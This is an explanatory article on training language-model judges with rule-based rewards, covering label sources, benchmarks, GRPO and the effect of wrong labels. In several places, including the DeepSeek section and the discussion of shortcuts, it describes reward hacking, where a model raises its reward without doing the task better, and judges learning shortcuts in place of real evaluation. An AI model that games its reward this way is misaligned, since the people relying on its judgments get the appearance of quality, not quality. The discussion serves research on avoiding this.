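# Training Language-Model Judges with Rule-Based Rewards Instead of Human Annotation

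## What a judge model is and why it can be trained by rule

A judge model is a language model that reads a question and one or more answers to it, reasons about them in text, and then picks the better answer or rates each one. Developers use judges mostly for tasks that have no answer key, such as giving advice, explaining things and writing essays. Since the spring of 2025, several research groups have trained judges by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned higher rewards. A short program computes the reward by comparing the judge's decision with a known label, so nobody has to write or grade the reasoning that led to it.

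*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains an early example of the task. A user asks for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. Assistant A, the plain language model LLaMA-13B, gives three near-identical lines about increasing the money supply. Assistant B, the same model with extra training on conversations, explains possible effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, explains in a few sentences that A is repetitive and lacks clear examples, while B is relevant and accurate, and concludes that B is more helpful. This explanation is the judge's rationale, and the preference for B is its verdict.

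That rationale contains a mistake. Assistant B wrote that rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, but bond purchases normally push rates down. GPT-4 treated this claim as accurate. B's answer is still clearly better, so the verdict is correct, and anyone who checked only the verdict would have marked GPT-4 as fully correct.

### What judges are for

Zheng and colleagues wanted to evaluate chatbots without paying people to compare thousands of answers. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Taught Evaluators* that many public leaderboards now use a fixed judge model for the same reason.

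A judge can also choose among several samples from one model. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a knockout tournament in which a program pairs the candidate answers at random, the judge picks a winner from each pair, and the winners advance to the next round. With 32 candidates, this takes 31 comparisons over five rounds. A developer who needs a rating for every answer can instead have the judge compare every pair (496 comparisons for the same 32) and convert the wins and losses into ratings with the Elo system from chess. These ratings can then serve as the reward for training another model. The judge's accuracy matters most in this last use, because the other model learns to produce whatever the judge favours.

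The traditional tool for rewarding another model is a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number for an answer. Its developers take a language model, remove the layer that produces words, and put in a layer that produces a single score. They then train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one question and a label saying which is better. The usual training formula, known as Bradley-Terry, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that answer *a* beats answer *b*:

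P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(*a*) − r(*b*))))

Here r is the model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, which makes the labels more probable.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, grant that scalar models are direct and often effective, but object that they are opaque. Someone who sees a low score cannot tell whether the model reacted to a factual error or to the tone. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey, add that swapping the output layer leaves the model's ability to write unused and can distort what it learned in earlier training. There is a practical difference too, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*,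 stress: a scalar model usually returns the same number however often one runs it, while a developer can sample a judge many times and combine its verdicts by vote. (Some hybrids write a critique and then attach a separate numerical score.)

Writing out this reasoning takes computing time. The pairwise judges trained in *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mostly settled at around 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per comparison. At that length, comparing every pair among 32 answers to a single question would take 496 comparisons and about a quarter of a million tokens, while a scalar model would produce just 32 scores and no text.

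### Pairwise and pointwise judging

In the bond example, GPT-4 was a pairwise judge, which compares two answers in one prompt. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time. Whitehouse and colleagues used a prompt for each kind. In the pairwise prompt, they tell the judge to set out its criteria, compare the responses in detail and, when helpful, write its own reference answer. They also tell it to disregard the order and length of the responses and the assistants' names. The judge then puts A or B in a marked place at the end. In the pointwise prompt, they show the judge a single response and ask for a score from 0 to 10, with at most one decimal place.

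Neither format is better for every purpose. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise judging scales badly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Pairwise judges also have position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, which a judge that sees only one answer avoids. Pointwise scores may miss small differences between two answers, and they may shift more than relative judgments do when someone changes the judge model. A pointwise judge can also give both answers the same score and so fail to choose.

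Papers use the term "pointwise" in different ways. Liu and colleagues call their judge pointwise because it gives each answer its own score, though it can read several answers in one prompt. In the stricter sense, a pointwise judge scores each answer without seeing the competing one.

### Checking a verdict by program

However long the rationale, the verdict is only a letter or a couple of numbers. If the label is already known, a program can compare the two, and this comparison is enough to train on. Chen and colleagues state the task formally in *RM-R1*. Each training item consists of a prompt *x*, two answers *y*ₐ and *y*ᵦ, and a label *l* that names the better one. The judge writes a text *j*, and a program extracts from it the predicted label *l̂*. Training then tries to maximise

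E[ 1(*l̂* = *l*) ]

where the expression in brackets equals 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over the training items and the judge's sampled texts. The objective contains no term for the quality of the reasoning in *j*. A judge may reason in any way it likes, provided that the reasoning tends to end in the right letter.

Researchers were already training models on mathematics this way when the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method widely known in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model had to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. An attempt earned 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s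 AI models* explains. A second rule rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the right tags. For the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate worked solutions, because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. Others soon tried to extend the approach beyond mathematics and programming, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

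Both of DeepSeek's rewards are rule-based, meaning that a fixed program computes them. A learned reward comes from another trained model, such as a scalar reward model. DeepSeek chose not to use learned rewards for reasoning tasks because it had observed that large-scale training with them leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing time and complicated the training process.

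For general questions, though, DeepSeek had no rule to apply, because no program can determine whether advice is helpful. So the company used an earlier DeepSeek model as a judge to label 66,000 preference pairs, trained a scalar model on them, and used the scalar model's scores as a reward. It used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

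Rule-trained judges are a way around this obstacle. A program cannot grade an open-ended answer, but it can grade a verdict about two such answers when one is known to be worse. Whitehouse and colleagues describe their method as turning prompts both with and without checkable answers into judging tasks with checkable verdicts. The trained judge can then reward another model on questions that no rule covers. However, the rule protects only the judge's own training. When the judge is used to train another model, it is a learned reward, and DeepSeek's reason for distrusting learned rewards applies to it.

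The analogy with mathematics is also imperfect. A preference label is only as good as the process that produced it, while the correct answer to a sum doesn't depend on who wrote the answer key. And because a verdict between two answers has only two possible values, a judge that guesses blindly will earn the reward half the time, whereas wrong derivations rarely reach the right number by luck. A matching verdict is therefore much weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a matching answer to a hard problem.

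### Why not imitate good rationales?

An alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the judge to reproduce written rationales word by word. Paying people to write the rationales is expensive, and researchers more often have a stronger model write them. For *RM-R1*, a strong model such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet received preference pairs and their labels, and explained why the preferred answer was better. The judge then learned to reproduce the explanation and the label.

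Training by imitation rewards a judge for resembling the example text, whether or not a given phrase helped reach the verdict. Chen and colleagues argue that judges trained this way often overfit to patterns in the examples and generalise poorly. A paper from another group, *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), sorted judging tasks into five categories and found that supervised fine-tuning helped less in categories where more of the questions called for reasoning. The trend is weak, since it rests on five categories and the fitted line explains only about half the variation between them, so it is more a reason to try other methods than proof that imitation fails.

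Most groups combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the full reasoning ability of an ordinary instruction-following model, so they added a stage of imitation first. *Reward Reasoning Model* needs no written examples of judging, but it starts from models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. *J1* and *JudgeLRM* apply reinforcement learning directly to ordinary instruction-following models. None of these methods uses human-written rationales, but some of the judges had other rationales to copy.

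### From prompted judges to reinforcement learning

In 2023 a judge was simply a capable model with a suitable prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. They also found that it misgraded answers to an elementary math problem it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it.

According to *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025), researchers began to fine-tune open models as judges, such as JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, because relying on a company's model raised privacy concerns and made evaluations hard to reproduce. They typically trained these judges on preference data with written judgments attached.

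In August 2024, Wang and colleagues at Meta trained a judge without human preference labels. They had a model produce pairs of answers in which one was deliberately worse, sampled 15 judgments of each pair, and discarded every judgment that didn't pick the intended better answer. They fine-tuned the judge on one of the remaining judgments for each pair, then repeated the cycle with the improved judge. A program was already checking verdicts, but only to filter the training data, so the judge learned nothing from its wrong judgments.

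*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2025) introduced EvalPlanner, which trains a judge on incorrect attempts as well as correct ones. The judge writes a plan for the evaluation, carries it out and then gives a verdict. Training uses preference optimisation, which contrasts correct attempts with incorrect ones and makes the judge more likely to produce the correct ones. EvalPlanner still works in rounds, collecting a batch of attempts before training on them. In online reinforcement learning, the judge produces new attempts throughout training and the rule scores them as they come.

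Six papers took this last step in the spring of 2025, most of them using GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same item:

- DeepSeek-GRM, from Liu and colleagues, writes its own principles for each question, criticises the answers in the light of them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10.
- JudgeLRM, a pair of small models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, scores two answers from 1 to 10 and earns reward for the scores as well as for the order they imply.
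- RM-R1 first decides whether a question calls for reasoning or is ordinary chat, then either solves the problem itself or writes a weighted list of criteria.
- J1 learns from synthetic preference pairs alone and sees each pair in both orders.
- Think-J starts by imitating just 707 selected examples, then improves through either stored comparisons or an online rule.
- Reward Reasoning Model compares exactly two answers, allows no ties, and handles larger sets through the tournaments described above.

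### The benchmarks

Researchers test these judges on answers that are already labeled. RewardBench, from 2024, contains about 3,000 preference pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Malik and colleagues followed it with RewardBench 2 in 2025. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses RewardBench 2 as prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. RM-Bench has about 4,000 items and tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content and isn't swayed by style. JudgeBench has difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and judge papers often use the 350 pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the answers.

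Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE, is the largest of the five and has two halves. PPE Preference contains 10,200 pairs of answers from 20 models, in more than 120 languages, with votes from users of the public website Chatbot Arena. PPE Correctness contains 12,700 pairs drawn from established tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following that have right answers. PPE uses tasks chosen to predict how well a model will perform after training against a given reward model, without running the full training.

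Scores on these benchmarks are not directly comparable. For RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, Whitehouse and colleagues follow earlier practice and show the judge each pair of answers once, in random order. For JudgeBench, they count a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would score about 50% by the first measure and zero by the second.

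## Where the labels come from without human annotators

Paid annotators label most preference data. Wang and colleagues argue that human judgments are costly to collect and become outdated as models improve. Several groups therefore describe their judges as trained without human annotation, but the amount of human work involved varies widely.

### How much human work is left

*Think-J* relies on existing human preference labels but works "without requiring extra human annotations", according to its abstract. Huang and colleagues train on HelpSteer2-Preference and HH-RLHF, two public datasets from Nvidia and Anthropic in which people chose the better answers. DeepSeek-R1, not people, wrote the rationales for the 707 examples that the judge imitates at the start. To select these examples, Huang and colleagues took 10,000 pairs from an existing preference collection, kept the ones that judge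 models got wrong at least once in three tries, and then removed near-duplicates and pairs that failed an accuracy check. They kept only the short explanation that followed DeepSeek-R1's long deliberation.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge, TIR-Judge, that can write and run Python code while it reasons. One version first imitates about 10,000 judgments by a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, has no such teacher, which is what the "Zero" refers to, and learns only from its own attempts. Both versions still rely on human labels. They use the same 26,361 training examples. According to the paper's list of datasets, a program labelled 14,389 of these, and the other 11,972 come from datasets that the paper describes as human-labelled. The human-labelled datasets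 supply all 5,000 examples about helpfulness and safety, where a program has little to check.

Whitehouse and colleagues train J1 on 22,000 synthetic preference pairs, whose labels follow from how someone made or checked the answers, so no person labelled them. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), points out that many self-trained judges still depend on human-written prompts, a human-designed judging format, or a starting model that had already learned from supervised examples. Models also pass on what they learned from human text. J1's pairs were first made for EvalPlanner, and *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that the Llama models behind that data can reproduce stereotypes and biases from their pre-training.

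Developers can also replace the annotator with a model's ratings. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, which the survey describes, one model writes several answers, rates them, and trains on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-rated answers. If the model wrongly favors long answers, for example, the labels will reflect that bias. Synthetic pairs, which can be built in several ways, are an attempt to make labels depend less on the preferences of any person or model.

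### Answering an altered instruction

For requests without an answer key, Whitehouse and colleagues use a method from *Self-Taught Evaluators*. A language model writes a "noisy" variant of the user's instruction and answers it. That answer serves as the worse response to the original instruction. J1's training set contains 17,000 such pairs, built from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT.

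An invented example shows the steps:

1. A user asks how to keep cut basil fresh for a week.
2. A model answers that the user should trim the stems, stand them in a glass of water, cover the leaves loosely with a bag and change the water every two days. This is the better answer.
3. A model rewrites the question as a related one: how to grow a new basil plant from a cutting.
4. The model answers the rewritten question. It says to cut just below a leaf joint, strip the lower leaves, stand the stem in water on a sunny windowsill, and pot it once it has roots. This is the worse answer.
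5. A program throws away the rewritten question and shows the judge the original one with both answers. The label is A if the storage advice comes first and B if it comes second.

The advice on growing basil counts as worse only because it answers a question the user didn't ask, even though it may be flawless. Nobody has to read either answer to assign that label.

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, training on such pairs raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on RewardBench from 75.4% to 88.3%, which matched the best reward models trained on labelled examples at the time.

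That method's filter, which keeps only judgments that match the label, is a weak defence against bad labels. Suppose a label is wrong and the judge agrees with it only 10% of the time. Over 15 independent samples, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. Any judgment that agrees can then enter the training set, along with its argument for the wrong answer.

Labels can go wrong in two ways. First, the altered instruction may be too close to the original. If the model had only changed "a week" to "ten days", its answer to the altered instruction would have served the user just as well, and the label would be arbitrary. Second, the answer labelled as better may be bad. If the model had told the user to put the basil in the fridge, where the leaves tend to blacken, that answer would still be labelled better than the growing advice, even though the growing advice would have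 kept the basil fresher by putting the stems in water at room temperature.

Users wrote the original questions, but the human judgment in this method is the researchers' decision that straying from the question makes an answer worse. That is a reasonable standard, but it leaves out most of what people mean by quality. A judge could get the basil pair right by checking only which answer is about storing basil, and not whether the advice is accurate, clear or complete. This shortcut is inferred from how the pairs are made, and no one has measured how much trained judges rely on it. If the inference is right, the problem is hard to fix, because alterations that stay closer to the original question are harder to spot by topic but also more likely to produce an answer that isn't worse.

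### Checking answers against solutions and rules

When a problem has an answer key, the label can be based on whether a response is correct. J1's other 5,000 pairs come from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems with known solutions. A model attempts each problem, and attempts that don't match the known answer become the worse responses. Xu and colleagues do the same with MATH and three other collections of mathematics and general reasoning problems. They sample answers from four open models made by Alibaba and Google and check the mathematics with a program called math-verify.

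People wrote most of these problems and solutions, so this method reuses human work from another task. An error in the answer key reverses the label. A more common difficulty is probably that the answer with the correct result isn't always the better one. A clear derivation with a mistake in the last line is labeled worse than a muddled one that reaches the right number, though a student might learn more from the clear one.

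A judge can also do well on such pairs by solving the problem itself and looking for the answer that matches its own result. This is a sensible way to check correctness, but it gives the judge little practice in evaluating an explanation. Mixing models may create another shortcut, because if the strongest of the four writes most of the correct answers, a judge could learn to recognise that model's style. Both shortcuts are inferences, but Xu and colleagues did worry about the general problem. When they gave the judge lists of candidates, they made sure that the wrong ones ended in a different result from the right one, to prevent "trivial shortcut solutions".

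A program can check some instructions even when the task is open-ended. Xu and colleagues use prompts with explicit constraints on wording or structure, and a program tests whether each answer obeys them. In one of their evaluation examples, a user wants a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. The first answer has 58 Os and is all in capitals. The second has 60 Os but contains some lower-case text, so the first wins. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of code and chose correctly. Qwen3-8B, the untrained model it started from, tried to count without code, got 23 and 20, and chose the second answer because it judged 20 to be more than 23.

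Neither count measures the letter's quality. A warm, well-written letter with 39 Os would lose to nonsense with 40. This narrow standard is partly deliberate, since TIR-Judge is prompted to ignore style, tone and fluency unless they affect compliance with the instruction. Training a judge of letter quality would require different labels.

### Running programs against tests

Computer code can be checked more strictly because a machine can run it. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters to choose between two candidate programs. Prepared test cases, called unit tests, determine which program is correct, as in DeepSeek-R1's training. The judge receives a reward of 1 for choosing a program that passes, 0.5 for choosing one that fails, and 0 if its output has the wrong format. In both training and later use, the judge is given only the problem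 and the candidate programs, not the tests.

Humans contribute the tests here, and a label is wrong when the tests miss a fault. BigCodeBench, one of the two benchmarks that Qin and colleagues use, has an average of 5.6 tests per task. Together they exercise about 99% of the code's branches, the alternative paths that a program can take. This coverage is thorough by the usual standards, but a program can handle every branch correctly on the tested inputs and still fail on others. Tests also usually don't measure whether code is readable or easy to maintain. A judge might learn to associate passing with surface features, such as the style of the stronger of the two models that wrote the training candidates, though this too is an inference.

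Pairs are useful only if one program passes and the other fails. If both pass, either choice is correct. Such pairs become a problem as the models that write the code improve. When DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale wrote four candidates for each of 131 recent problems, all four passed on 63.4% of the problems. On the problems with mixed results, JURIST chose a passing program 90.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for random choice.

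Even accurate labels can be labels for the wrong pairs. Qin and colleagues have plenty of older programming problems, but these are easier than the ones the judge will face, and weaker models wrote the candidate programs. They also have a small set of newer problems with candidates from stronger models. Their solution is to use the small set to decide how much each part of the large one should count. They divide the older problems into six groups by difficulty and source website, and give each group a weight. After each training step, they adjust the weights so as to reduce the judge's error on the newer problems. For a single training example *i*, leaving aside a rescaling by the optimiser, the change in weight is proportional to

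*g*ᵢ · *g*_new

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the judge's loss on that example, meaning the direction in which changing the model's parameters would increase the loss fastest, and *g*_new is the gradient on the newer problems. The product is positive when learning from the example also helps with the newer problems. It is close to zero when the judge has already mastered the example.

With this weighting, the programs the judge selected solved 84.7% of the test problems, compared with 83.4% when all older examples counted equally. Simply adding the newer problems to the training data gave 82.8%. Qin and colleagues report that the gain from weighting is statistically significant over ten random seeds. However, the seeds vary only the judge's sampling at test time, not its training, and the gain amounts to fewer than two of the 131 problems. The stronger result is that JURIST, a small model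 trained on test outcomes, matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, on hard problems for $0.23 per evaluation run instead of $106.48.

### Injected errors and majority answers

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to evaluate answers to questions about images, without answer keys or tests. A single model with 11 billion parameters writes the answers, deliberately makes some of them worse, and learns to judge. It is trained by filtered fine-tuning, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, but the labels would also work with online reinforcement learning.

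For captions and other long answers, the model describes the image twice and inserts errors into one description. In one of the paper's examples, the original describes a busy downtown area with skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys whose glass reflects the afternoon sun. The altered version describes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 storeys, whose brick "facades absorb the evening moonlight". The model is instructed to preserve style, structure and length, so that the judge has to look at the image to tell which description is wrong.

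The moonlight example suggests that this doesn't always work, because a judge could reject that description as odd without looking at the picture. This is again an inference, since Lin and colleagues do not test a judge that cannot see the images. The label also assumes that the original description was accurate. These models often describe objects that are not there, so an inserted "error" could occasionally correct a real one.

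For questions with short answers, Lin and colleagues sample 16 responses and treat the most common answer as the better one, provided that at least five responses agree. A randomly chosen different answer serves as the worse one. Five out of 16 is only 31%, so the "majority" answer can be one that the model gives less than a third of the time. Where the model has a consistent misconception, the label will be wrong, and the answer it marks as worse may be the correct one. (Some later methods go further and reward a judge directly for agreement, with no label at all.)

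Surprisingly, majority answers worked better than the datasets' own correct answers. When Lin and colleagues trained with each, the majority version did 8.6% better on average on one benchmark's reasoning questions and 9.5% better on another's questions about images. This was partly because more of the majority pairs passed the filter, leaving more data to train on. When Lin and colleagues cut the majority set to the same size, its advantage shrank but did not vanish. They suggest that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning by the judge, and give an example in which the judge based its verdict on style and missed a factual error. But this problem applies to both kinds of label, so it doesn't explain why the majority answers worked better.

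Over four rounds of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 38% to 54% on VL-RewardBench, a set of image-related preference pairs, and from 50% to 54% on the larger Multimodal RewardBench. The gains depended heavily on the kind of flaw in the training pairs. Accuracy at detecting invented details, which closely resemble the inserted errors, rose from 30% to 51%. Accuracy on safety questions rose only from 32% to 33%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to not having generated toxic or biased answers for the judge to reject. Choosing which errors to insert is the main human judgment left in this method.

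### How much wrong labels matter

All of these methods produce some wrong labels, and so do human annotators. If the errors are random, a rule-based reward can tolerate quite a lot of them. Suppose that a fraction *e* of the labels is reversed at random. A judge that picks the truly better answer then earns an average reward of 1 − *e*, and one that picks the worse answer earns *e*. The advantage of being right is

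(1 − *e*) − *e* = 1 − 2*e*

With 20% of labels reversed, a correct judgment still receives 0.6 more reward on average than an incorrect one. Wrong labels shrink this gap, but correct judgments receive more reward on average as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested how well judges tolerate poor labels. They divided HH-RLHF into four groups by quality and, on each group, trained a reasoning judge with their own method and a classifier, which is in effect a scalar reward model. On the two better groups, the classifier matched or beat the reasoning judge. On the two worse groups, the classifier's accuracy fell sharply, even below random guessing, while the reasoning judge's stayed fairly stable. A classifier trained on random labels should score about 50%, so a lower score suggests that many labels in these groups marked the worse response as better.

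Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the judge more robust. Their experiment shows that the full method is more robust, but the reasoning may not be the cause. The judge starts by imitating the 707 selected examples, and for Llama-3-8B this step alone raised accuracy on RewardBench from 68.8% to 76.5%. Even if the judge then learned nothing from the poor labels, its accuracy would still look stable. They say they mixed the same 707 examples into every training set for fairness, but a classifier can use only the labels, not the rationales. Their measure of label quality, the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers, is also somewhat doubtful, because a small gap can mean that the answers are equally good rather than that the label is wrong.

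Noisy labels seem to do much more harm in the starting examples than in the rewards. When Huang and colleagues replaced the starting examples with 1,000 from Chatbot Arena, whose labels they describe as relatively noisy, accuracy on RewardBench was 68.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 68.8%. A random sample of the same size from a cleaner collection gave 75.4%. The two collections differ in more than their noise, so this is only suggestive, but it fits how the two kinds of training work. A judge that imitates a rationale for a wrong label learns the whole bad argument, whereas a wrong reward only makes a judgment somewhat more or less likely.

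Errors in synthetic labels are harder to handle than random noise because they tend to follow a pattern. If a model consistently misreads one kind of chart, the majority vote will mislabel most questions about those charts. For those questions, the error rate *e* is above one half, so 1 − 2*e* is negative, and a judge trained by reinforcement learning would get more reward by making the same mistake.

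## The verdict reward and the training loop

Once a pair has a label, a few lines of code can compute the reward. The judge must end its output in a fixed form so that a program can find the verdict. Huang and colleagues require a closing sentence such as "Therefore, Response (a) is better". The verdict reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, so an output without a readable verdict gets 0. Some groups add reward terms for format or scores.

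The reward is a single number for several hundred tokens, and it doesn't show which tokens helped. GRPO works around this by comparing several rollouts of the same input. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a DeepSeek paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced it as a variant of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), then the usual algorithm, that needs less memory and compute. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward, and makes a rollout more likely if its reward exceeds the prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the model in training, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward comes only at the end. GRPO drops the value model and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average instead. The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* came from a trained reward model. Rule-trained judges keep the algorithm but replace the reward model with the rule-based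 comparison above.

### One training step

Suppose that the label marks answer A as better, and that the judge writes eight rollouts per pair, as in Think-J.

1. The judge reads the pair and writes the eight rollouts. It picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so the rollouts differ.
2. A program extracts the verdicts. Six are A and two are B.
3. The program pays 1 for each A and 0 for each B. The mean reward is 0.75.
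4. The program standardises the rewards within the group. Their standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.577, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.732.
5. Every token in a rollout, from the first word of the rationale to the verdict, receives that rollout's advantage. The optimiser then changes the judge's parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.
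6. Two limits, described below, keep the change small and hold the judge near its starting model.

Huang and colleagues process 1,024 pairs per batch, so each batch contains 8,192 judgments. Whitehouse and colleagues use five rollouts per pair.

Each wrong rollout in the example gets three times the weight of a correct one because there are a third as many wrong rollouts. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), the advantage of a correct rollout is always the square root of the number of wrong rollouts divided by the number of correct ones, here √(2/6). If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, and that of the seven others −0.38 each.

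Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a compact formula for the combined effect of a group. Leaving aside the two limits, the update is

g = σ · (s₊ − s₋)

where σ is the group's standard deviation. For each rollout there is a direction in which to change the parameters to make that rollout more likely; s₊ is the average of these directions over the correct rollouts, and s₋ is the average over the wrong ones. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out.

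This explains how a reward that ignores the rationale can still change it. If the six correct rollouts recompute a sum in the answers and the two wrong ones do not, recomputing becomes more likely. For a stock opening phrase that appears in all eight, the updates cancel out. But the formula also reinforces anything else that happens to accompany correct verdicts, including bad arguments. *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, but that requires a trained model to grade the steps, which the verdict rule is meant to avoid.

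Mislabelling a pair turns every reward of 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. In the formula, the standard deviation stays the same and every advantage changes sign, so the wrong label pushes the judge in the opposite direction with the same strength as the right label would have. If a fraction *e* of labels is reversed at random, the average update is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, as is the average reward gap.

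Standardising removes the scale of the reward as well, so rewards of +1 and −1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Whitehouse and colleagues tested something close to this by adding a negative reward for incorrect verdicts when training their judge with 8 billion parameters. They concluded that it made the results marginally worse, although JudgeBench rose from 42.0% to 44.9% while RM-Bench fell from 73.4% to 70.8%. If their software divides by the standard deviation and nearly all outputs contain a verdict, the two versions should have received almost identical training, and the differences would mostly reflect chance variation between training runs. This is an inference, but it is a reason for caution about other gaps of two or three points between single runs.

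### The objective and its two limits

In full, GRPO adjusts the judge to maximise

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ( min( ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·Dᵢₜ ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the judge's parameters, and E for the average over training pairs and sampled groups.
- G is the number of rollouts in a group, oᵢ is the *i*-th rollout, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, and *t* counts its tokens.
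- Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage, (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (their standard deviation).
- ρᵢₜ is the probability that the judge now gives to token *t* of rollout *i*, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the rollout.
- The clip function cuts off ρᵢₜ below 1 − ε and above 1 + ε.
- Dᵢₜ measures how far the judge has drifted from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting model, and β sets the price of drifting.

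The clip matters because developers usually make several updates from one batch. Huang and colleagues use each batch in portions of 256 pairs. For the first portion, the judge is still the model that wrote the rollouts, so every ρ equals 1. By the fourth, the earlier updates have changed the judge. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the clip removes any further gain from raising a token's probability by more than 20% in a correct rollout or lowering it by more than 20% in a wrong one.

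*DAPO* (2025), a paper by ByteDance and several universities about training models on mathematics, points out that this limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Unlikely tokens, which might open a new line of reasoning, therefore become more probable only slowly. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.

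The drift penalty works on each token. If *q* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the judge's, then

D = q − log q − 1

D is zero when both models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. For a token that the judge makes twice as likely as the reference model does, *q* is 0.5 and D is about 0.19. Think-J sets β to 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so the penalty for that token is about 0.0002, far smaller than an advantage of 0.577.

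One traditional purpose of such a penalty is to stop a model from exploiting errors in a trained reward model. A fixed rule has no such errors, so the case for the penalty is weaker here, though the labels the rule uses may still be wrong. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning.

Whitehouse and colleagues tried four values of β between 0 and 0.1 for their 8-billion-parameter judge and chose 0.01, which gave the best accuracy on development data. Setting β to zero, which removes the drift penalty, changed five of their six benchmark scores by less than a point. The sixth, RM-Bench, fell from 73.4% to 69.8%, a change not much larger than the one from the negative reward. For the 70-billion-parameter judge, they set β to zero to encourage exploration. Their results give little reason to think that the drift penalty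 matters much for judges, at least in training runs of this length.

### Pairs that teach nothing

If all eight verdicts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so Chen and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator in JudgeLRM to avoid dividing by zero.) The eight rationales then take computing time to generate but provide no training signal.

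If the judge gets a particular pair right with probability *p*, the chance of such a unanimous group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For eight rollouts and *p* = 0.75, this rate is 10%. For *p* = 0.95 it is 66%, and it would be 77% with J1's five rollouts. A judge therefore learns from fewer of its pairs as it improves. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates.

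Larger groups help, but the number of rollouts needed depends on the item's difficulty. Bay and Yearick compare the average update from a group with the update from an unlimited number of rollouts. When the model succeeds half the time, 11 rollouts give 95% of the full update. When it succeeds 5% or 95% of the time, reaching that level takes 69 rollouts.

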